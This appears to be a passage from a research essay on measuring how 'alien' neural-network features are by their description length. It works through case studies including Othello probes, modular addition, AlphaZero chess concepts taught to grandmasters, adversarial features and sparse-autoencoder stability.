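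Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers met this standard for the tokens they promote, but more than half did in the last layer. For the tokens that activate a feature, many features met the standard in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the network. In both sizes of Gemma 2 that they tested, the share of semantic features was high at the start, lower in the middle and high again at the end. Boggust and colleagues found a rise through the layers of one of those models, so the trend depends on what the description is about.

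Liu and Deng tested whether these links to output tokens were real by switching features off. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar feature without a clear set of tokens did. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on outputs are often more abstract than those based on inputs, and that combining the two sometimes reveals a meaning that neither shows alone.

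Whether late features are more alien, and not just more complicated, depends on how long their rules are in the network's own terms. If each layer's features were described using those of the layer before, a feature at any depth might need only a few terms. The gap between the human description and the network's would then widen with depth. If both descriptions grew together, later features would be more complicated but no more alien. The published surveys contain only human-readable descriptions, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

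## Case studies: features that looked foreign to their investigators

Some features that seemed hard to read became simple when researchers described them in other terms. Comparing their description lengths before and after shows how much of a high score can come from a poor vocabulary. None of the researchers computed these lengths, but they published enough detail to calculate several of them.

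### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board, and each move captures the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves, using 20 million games of random legal play. They gave it each game only as a list of squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

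Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, separate classifiers that predicted from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

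Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is then "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. With these labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same result and offers a reason for it. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own, so their colour doesn't matter.

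For a square with a disc on it, the lengths in the two vocabularies are mirror images:

| Basic properties | Formula for "mine" | Formula for "black" |
|---|---|---|
| black, odd-numbered move | (black and odd) or (not black and not odd): 4 literals | black: 1 literal |
| mine, odd-numbered move | mine: 1 literal | (mine and odd) or (not mine and not odd): 4 literals |

This has the same structure as "green" and "grue", and it explains why the linear probes failed. If the network has one direction for "mine" and another for odd-numbered moves, a disc is black when both hold or neither does, and no weighted sum of the two can compute its colour. A linear probe can still recognize empty squares, which are 53% of all squares. If it got those right and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about 76%. The best linear probes in the two studies scored 75% and 80%.

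The difference of three literals understates how strange the feature could have looked, because one property missing from the vocabulary can make a simple feature score like a random one. Take 1,000 positions in which a certain square holds a disc, and suppose the disc is "mine" in half of them. If the vocabulary has no term for odd-numbered moves, the rule "black" is right only about half the time, so it saves nothing over listing the 500 positions, which takes 995 bits. With the term, the four-literal rule is right about 99% of the time, and listing the ten exceptions takes 78 bits.

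Using a grammar fitted to people would probably have avoided this mistake, because "mine" is an ordinary word and players surely think about which discs are their own. The feature looked foreign only because it didn't match the labels the first investigators chose. Nanda and colleagues treat the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

They also checked that the network uses these directions. When they pushed its activity for one square from "yours" towards "mine", its predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.72 when they left the activity alone. The result also extends to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

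### Addition on a circle

The next case looks more alien because the network does addition in a way that nobody would teach a child. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network turns each number into an angle, and does this at five different speeds. At one speed, each unit adds 14/113 of a full turn. The network represents the cosine and sine of each angle, then combines those for a and b with an identity from school trigonometry:

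cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network computes the cosine of the angle for a + b. For every possible answer c, it then finds the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 when c is correct.

One speed would not be enough. At 14/113 of a turn per unit, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away, which is almost a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998. At 35/113, another of the five speeds, its cosine is −0.99. If all five speeds count equally, the cosines add up to 5 for the correct answer and about 1.4 for the answer that is wrong by 8.

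Strong evidence suggests that the network works this way. Removing any of the five speeds from its output made it perform much worse, while removing everything else made it perform slightly better. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple function of a single speed.

One direction in the network follows the cosine for the speed 14/113. If it counts as active when that cosine is above zero, it is active for 6,441 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and this firing set has at least three descriptions. The table assumes that each symbol in a formula takes five bits.

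| Vocabulary | Description | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers | a list of 6,441 pairs | 12,761 |
| Adds addition and remainders | (a + b) mod 113 is one of 57 listed values | 134 |
| Adds the cosine | cos(2π × 14 × (a + b) ÷ 113) > 0 | 60 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from addition, which any adult knows. The trigonometry matters more when the features for all five speeds are scored together, because five lists of remainders take about 570 bits and one formula with five speeds takes about 85. The formula can also be pictured as a clock hand that starts at twelve and turns 14/113 of a circle for every unit of the sum. The feature is active if the hand stops in the top half of the dial. The cosine accounts for 93% of the variation in the real direction, so a full score would include some exceptions, probably where the hand stops near the edge of that half.

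The network itself moved from a list to a rule during training. It trained on 30% of the pairs and at first memorized their answers, which would take about 26,000 bits to list. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it also began to answer the other 70% correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that this happened only when training penalized large weights or discouraged memorization in some other way. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorization does, so the penalty favoured it, much as a two-part code favours a rule over a long list.

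However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks trained on modular addition with different settings can learn different mechanisms. A network grammar fitted to one network may therefore give the wrong description lengths for another that solves the same problem.

Language models seem to add in a related way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models on the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They found that the models place each number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. These periods are much more familiar than 14/113 of a turn. The period of 2 separates odd numbers from even, and the period of 10 gives the last digit.

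Scoring one direction at a time would hide the simple feature that the cosine and sine represent together. The cosine with a period of 10 is positive for numbers that end in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2, which looks like an arbitrary set. The sine with the same period is positive for numbers that end in 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each needs a list of digits when described separately, but together they place the last digit on a circle. A researcher who scored them as a pair could describe them simply as representing a number's last digit.

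To test whether the model GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2. Inserting the model's own state for the right number raised it by 8.3, so the helix captures most of the information the model uses for addition. A general-purpose summary with as many components as the helix raised the score by 6.1.

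The general-purpose summary beat the helix on three of five other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The models may also represent numbers in some way that the helix misses. Nikankin and colleagues instead propose that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb held in particular neurons. If they are right, a single formula makes the computation look simpler than it is.

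### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Nobody has found a short formula for the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong matches between its representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the final version of the study in which the grandmasters took part, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that had no such match.

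The researchers started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had searched. They looked for a direction in the network that scored the chosen line at least as high as the worse ones at every step, and preferred directions that used few neurons. They then used other positions where the same direction favoured the chosen line as examples of the concept.

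The researchers then taught each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero whose moves on the examples rarely matched the final version's, and kept the concepts that helped it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty score described earlier removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 18 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same ones. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

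| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because scores can only change by whole puzzles, and with eight rises and two falls the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the published standard error implies.

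It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier by chance, and that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped rule this out. The study had such a control only for the network students, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

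One concept shows why a formula is hard to write. In the first puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5, let Black attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen, so the detour only looks like a waste of time. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

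Two of four is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can learn a chess concept without a short rule, much as children learn to recognize their family. Teaching people a concept is a direct test of whether they can learn it, and it needs no grammar.

The same kind of test could work for a language model's features. Participants would see texts marked by whether the feature fires, without being given a label for the feature, and then sort new texts. A second group would train on a different feature but sort the same new texts, to separate learning this feature from getting better at the task. Each feature would need more than four test items, because someone guessing between two answers would get at least three of four right 31% of the time, but at least 28 of 40 right less than 1% of the time. Testing thousands of features this way would take too many people, but testing a few dozen features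 could check whether the description-length score works. If features with long descriptions proved easy to teach, the human grammar would be missing something that people use.

Even then, the test would have to include unpromising features. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned, so we can infer little from their success about the 97.6% that the filter removed. Those could include real concepts that are hard to teach as well as meaningless directions.

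### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide a better candidate for a concept that people can't learn. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier confuse one object with another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that such changes exploit real patterns in the data, though many researchers had treated the resulting adversarial examples as malfunctions. The paper called these patterns non-robust features and described them as highly predictive but brittle, and therefore "incomprehensible to humans".

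In one experiment, the researchers slightly altered photographs so that a classifier mislabeled them, then used the wrong labels to train a new network. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be classified as a cat and labeled "cat". These labels look like mistakes to a person, but the new network still learned to classify ordinary, unaltered photographs, so the alterations must have carried information that also occurs in real pictures.

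A non-robust feature has no short rule in a vocabulary of ears, fur and whiskers, so a description would have to list most of its firing set. The Othello researchers found a vocabulary that made their features simple, but nobody has done this for non-robust features. A new vocabulary might not help people if the pattern is too faint for them to see. A photograph could be described briefly as containing a certain arrangement of tiny differences in brightness, but a viewer couldn't apply that description. The alienness gap would miss this kind of foreignness because it assumes that people can recognize the basic properties in their own grammar.

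Later work has questioned how much of the effect comes from features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. As its title indicates, the paper disputes that they are real features in this sense. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one network's weights instead of directly using non-robust features. Such a blind spot is an error rather than an alien concept, and its description would probably be long in any grammar.

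### Cases without a solution

A more recent case, from chess, is unresolved. Lomasov and colleagues found that probes for human concepts became less accurate in the deeper layers of a chess transformer, and they took this as a sign of "alien representations". Li and colleagues were in a similar position before anyone tried "mine" and "yours". Probes for human terms had done badly, and nobody knew which terms would do better.

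The comparison with Othello doesn't fully hold. There, probes with an extra layer could read the colours, which showed that the information was present in another form. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, but it did worse than the simple ones. The deeper layers could have discarded the human concepts, perhaps because by then the network only needs to evaluate a move, or the probe may have had too little data. Lomasov and colleagues had at most 1,740 annotated positions, while the linear probes in the second Othello study needed about 100,000 training samples. Neither explanation requires an alien concept, and the researchers did not look for terms that would describe the deeper layers better.

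Parts of the solved cases remain unexplained. From about halfway through an Othello game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board state. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty, such as checking whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it, but they didn't identify the shortcuts. Nobody yet knows whether these are as easy to describe as "mine".

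Published cases give a poor estimate of how many strange features will turn out to be simple, because researchers can write a paper when they discover that a puzzling feature means "mine", but usually not when they fail to explain one. Othello and modular addition are also small problems with exact rules, so the right terms existed and were easy to check. For language models, researchers could get a better estimate by picking features at random, scoring them, spending a fixed amount of time looking for better terms, and publishing the failures along with the successes.

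## What a high score would show about the limits of interpretability

Suppose a feature's shortest known description in human terms takes 600 bits, and no one has shortened it after a month of looking for better terms. There are four possible explanations, and each suggests a test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is complicated but human | Score familiar human concepts in the same grammar | Many of them take about 600 bits too |
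| The vocabulary lacks a term | Add basic properties and search again | The description becomes much shorter |
| The feature is a poor unit, produced by the tool that extracted it | Extract features again by other means | The feature disappears, or turns out to be a fragment of something simpler |
| No short description exists in any terms people could learn | Teach people the feature from examples | They fail, although they can learn other features this way |

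Several of these can be true of the same feature. Teaching people is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run that test last.

### Why a long description proves little

A short description that picks out nearly all the right contexts proves that people can describe when the feature fires. Anyone can check the description on new text, and no later discovery can make the shortest known description longer. A long description, however, shows only that nobody has found a shorter one.

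Searches miss short rules because there are too many to try. With 1,000 basic properties and their negations, there are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ ways to fill a formula with eight literals, not counting the choices of where to put "and" and "or". Many of these formulas are equivalent, but a computer testing a billion a second would need about 8 billion years to try them all.

If the grammar is as powerful as a programming language, no program can find the shortest description of every feature, however long it runs, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose a program could find the complexity of any string. We could use it to write a second program, perhaps 10,000 bits long, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But a 10,000-bit program would have printed that string, so its complexity can't be above a million bits. The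 first program therefore can't exist.

Proving that a feature has no short description is also hard. Khrapchenko's lower bound depends on pairs of objects that differ in exactly one property, and a sample of real text contains hardly any such pairs. Another approach is to count the possible descriptions. If a feature fires on 40 of 1,000 contexts, there are about 2²³⁸ possible sets of contexts it could fire on, but fewer than 2²⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 200 bits, so fewer than one in 270 billion of these sets can have such a description. However, a trained network's features are not a random selection from these sets, so this doesn't show that any particular feature lacks a short description.

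The alienness gap is even less certain, because it subtracts one upper limit from another. If the search in the human grammar misses a rule that is 100 bits shorter, the measured gap is 100 bits too large. The same miss in the network grammar makes the gap 100 bits too small, so a small measured gap doesn't prove that a feature is familiar.

### Comparing human concepts and adding terms

Whether 600 bits is a lot depends on how many bits human concepts take. Researchers could score categories such as sarcasm, legal disclaimers, or articles that an editor would put on the business page, using 500 members and 500 non-members of each. If several took about 600 bits, the feature's description length would be no reason to call it alien. People disagree about what is sarcastic, so researchers should score each person's labels separately. Otherwise the list of exceptions would partly measure that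 disagreement.

Adding terms can make descriptions trivially short. If "this feature fires" is allowed as a basic property, any feature can be described with one literal. To avoid this, researchers could choose new terms using half of the features and test whether those terms shorten the descriptions of the other half. They should also check that people can apply each term to new text. "Mine" would pass both tests for the Othello network, since it shortens the description of every square and any player can apply it.

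### Is the feature a real unit?

Most of the evidence about poor units concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if another run had a close match for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction used to rebuild the network's activity. Two runs shared 42% of their features in dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in the other eight.

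Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but the nearest feature in the other run was unrelated. A short description can therefore be accurate even if the feature is an accident of one training run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but their test was easier to pass because only the rebuilding directions had to match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

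| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of tokens on which a feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Removing unstable features, which another training run would not find, also damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Features that fire on odd fragments of words, which may look alien, are often unstable.

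Discarding all the unstable features would be a mistake, however, because taken together, those from one run occupy much the same region of the network's activity as those from another. Two maps of a town can have grid lines at different angles and still show the same streets. Gerasimov and colleagues think something similar often happens with unstable features, though they haven't shown that it explains all of them.

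Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest what such a region might contain. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that days of the week, colours and temperatures lie along curved shapes. An autoencoder can represent a curve by using a different feature for each stretch, but it often spreads the curve over many overlapping features. A researcher looking at one of these features may see no meaning in it, or a false one. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups by checking which features tend to fire together and which tend not to. As with the helix for numbers, such a group can have a far shorter description than its members.

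### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also changes what each feature represents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Training favours having few active features, so it favours the larger dictionary's nine combinations. The rule for each feature then has two literals, such as "blue" and "square", instead of one, although the network hasn't changed.

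Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found features in GPT-2 that combine several others. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some duplicated features the smaller autoencoder already had, while others improved its reconstruction by adding information it had missed. Leask and colleagues doubt that simply training larger autoencoders will produce a complete set of basic units.

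A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Researchers call this absorption, and it can make a simple concept look complicated. Naming one of GPT-2's tokens takes about 16 bits, so listing 20 exceptions like "lion" would add about 310 bits to the rule "starts with L".

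### Random networks and missing activity

If an extraction tool finds equally good features in a network that has learned nothing, its results on a trained network are weak evidence about learning. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks often scored well for interpretability, and that the gap between random and trained networks was wider for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, than for one with 6.9 billion. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, autoencoders explained 80–90% of the variance in that smallest model's activity, and about the same share in an untrained copy. Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply.

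In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn, for example by fixing its directions at random or limiting how far they could move.

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
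| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that the usual measures are easy to do well on, but not that full training learns nothing, because one of the restricted versions could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. That is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles.

A test on artificial data is more worrying, because the right answers are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. If real models are similar, a dictionary could miss most of a model's rare features and still reconstruct its activity fairly well.

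Every dictionary leaves some activity unexplained. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 11% of the variance was unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the error shrinks as dictionaries grow but seems to approach a floor above zero. The unexplained share also depends on the training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained for a single subject explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general ones. A survey that scores only the features in a dictionary misses the unexplained activity, which could include the patterns that are hardest to describe.

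Before treating a long description as evidence of an alien concept, researchers should check that the feature reappears with different starting weights, in dictionaries of other sizes and in at least one other type of autoencoder. Changing only the starting weights is not enough, because a shared design can produce the same mistake every time. An older design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

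### Teaching people a feature

If a feature passes these checks, researchers can try teaching it to people. The AlphaZero study did this with chess, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did something similar with image models, on a much larger scale, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it activated, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to activate. Other participants described features in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

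| Model | Training | Score for clicks (chance is 50) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 |

The four general-purpose models at the bottom all scored lower than ViT-B, the labelled-image model of the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that these models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. A more ordinary explanation is that their features tend to respond to larger, more diffuse areas, which makes it harder for people to see what each feature is responding to. People scored higher on models whose features responded to small areas (ρ = 0.91). The researchers found no significant link between a model's interpretability and its performance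 on three visual tasks, but with six models only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

The study also shows that a teaching test can mislead. In earlier experiments, people saw example images and then chose which of two new images activated a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated this but replaced the informative examples with images that activated the feature only moderately. Participants should have scored 50%, but for one model they scored 60%, apparently by working out what the feature was not. Confidence was also unreliable, since people felt surest about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for clicks.

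A successful lesson would suggest a gap in the human grammar. If the lesson failed, the reason might be that no learnable description exists, but the lesson could also have been too short or its examples badly chosen. Repeated failure with different methods would make the first explanation more likely but couldn't prove it.

### Do capable networks share human concepts?

How often researchers should expect such failures depends on whether capable networks tend towards human concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations. Alice's concept must meet two conditions:

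- Once its value is known, the separate parts of the observations give no further information about one another.
- Each part is enough on its own to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions, since it can be worked out from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, distant chunks provide no further information about each other. Suppose Alice's concept meets both conditions, and Bob has another concept that, once known, leaves the parts with no further information about each other. Bob's concept must then contain all the information that the parts share. That information includes Alice's concept, so Bob's concept determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only concepts that meet both conditions come with this guarantee.

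If the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's concept leaves a little uncertainty about Alice's. In a two-part code, this means the list of exceptions is short. The theorem sets no limit on the length of the rule that translates one concept into the other, so a feature could meet the conditions and still take 600 bits to describe. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which people and language models don't. Some features won't meet the conditions at all. For example, the rest of a text may give no clue that the next token is "54".

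Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is largely the default in practice, because people can learn words from a few examples and networks seem to contain many human concepts. The second observation is open to Pierucci and colleagues' objection that most methods start from human concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a different reason to expect familiar concepts in language models: they learn from human writing and so copy the way people simplify the world.

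The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

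Convergence is difficult to measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks can look more similar by chance, and that deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which inputs went together. When they corrected for it, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall structure, but networks still matched in which inputs were close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the trend because of how it treats the best-matching layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some large-scale relations between inputs converge, while exact distances agree much less.

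*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It finds that agreement between language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters is concentrated in the early processing of the input. Untrained models were more alike on its measure (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared design.

Even complete agreement between networks would not show that they agree with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, as additional support. All language models might share a feature that people lack, just as many of them process text in tokens. Convergence would make the network's side of the alienness gap similar across models, but the description in human terms could still be long.

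### Beyond human concepts

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has conjectured that as networks become more capable, their concepts approach human ones and then move beyond them. Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes a graph of this idea. Very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they can't fully express the concepts they need. Concepts then become clearer until models reach about human level. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien. In a comment on the post, Olah confirmed the summary was accurate and said he expected the later concepts to be very useful to anyone who could absorb them, but to take more and more effort to understand.

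The evidence for the conjecture was mostly that stronger image classifiers seemed to have clearer concepts. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that researchers didn't know how networks constructed these apparent concepts, and that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network's internals. Olah, commenting on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, warned readers not to take the graph too seriously, since it showed a vague intuition and was drawn for a talk in about 2017. The same post quotes Neel Nanda's observation that tiny language models are fairly easy to interpret, unlike tiny image models. The conjecture is therefore a weak basis for predictions about language models.

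Hewitt and colleagues also reject automatic convergence and expect the gap to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks. As a first step towards the new vocabulary they call for, they taught a language model new words by training only the numbers that represent those words. One of the words stood for the model's concept of a good response. Such a word lets people refer to the concept and ask the model about it, but they still have to learn what the word means.

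These positions predict different patterns of scores:

| Position | Human description lengths as models improve | Effect of adding new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Networks converge on human concepts | Fall, with gaps close to zero | Small |
| Networks pass beyond human concepts | Fall until about human level, then rise | Large at first, but people find the terms harder and harder to learn |
| People need new words | Stay high or rise in today's vocabulary | Large |

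Comparing models in this way would require dictionaries of similar size and quality, because feature splitting and absorption also change description lengths. Models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so Olah's conjecture would have to be tested one subject at a time. A fair test might support convergence for everyday topics but show that chess needs new words.

### When a feature fires and what it does

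None of these scores would show what a feature causes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses that finding this out requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model, and that the effect may differ between contexts.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score for how well its associated words match the text that activates it, and an output score for how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the desired topic.

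*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied, in two small language models, features that were most active on text in which an AI describes its own limitations. Turning these features up made one model write in a contemplative voice and the other write as "we". A label based on that text correctly describes when the features are active, but not how they affect the models' writing.

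Researchers found that a language model could do without any one of three features, but switching off all three at once made it produce placeholder text, even on unrelated tasks. An auditor could have a short, accurate rule for when each feature fires, test each one separately and still not discover that the model depends on them together.
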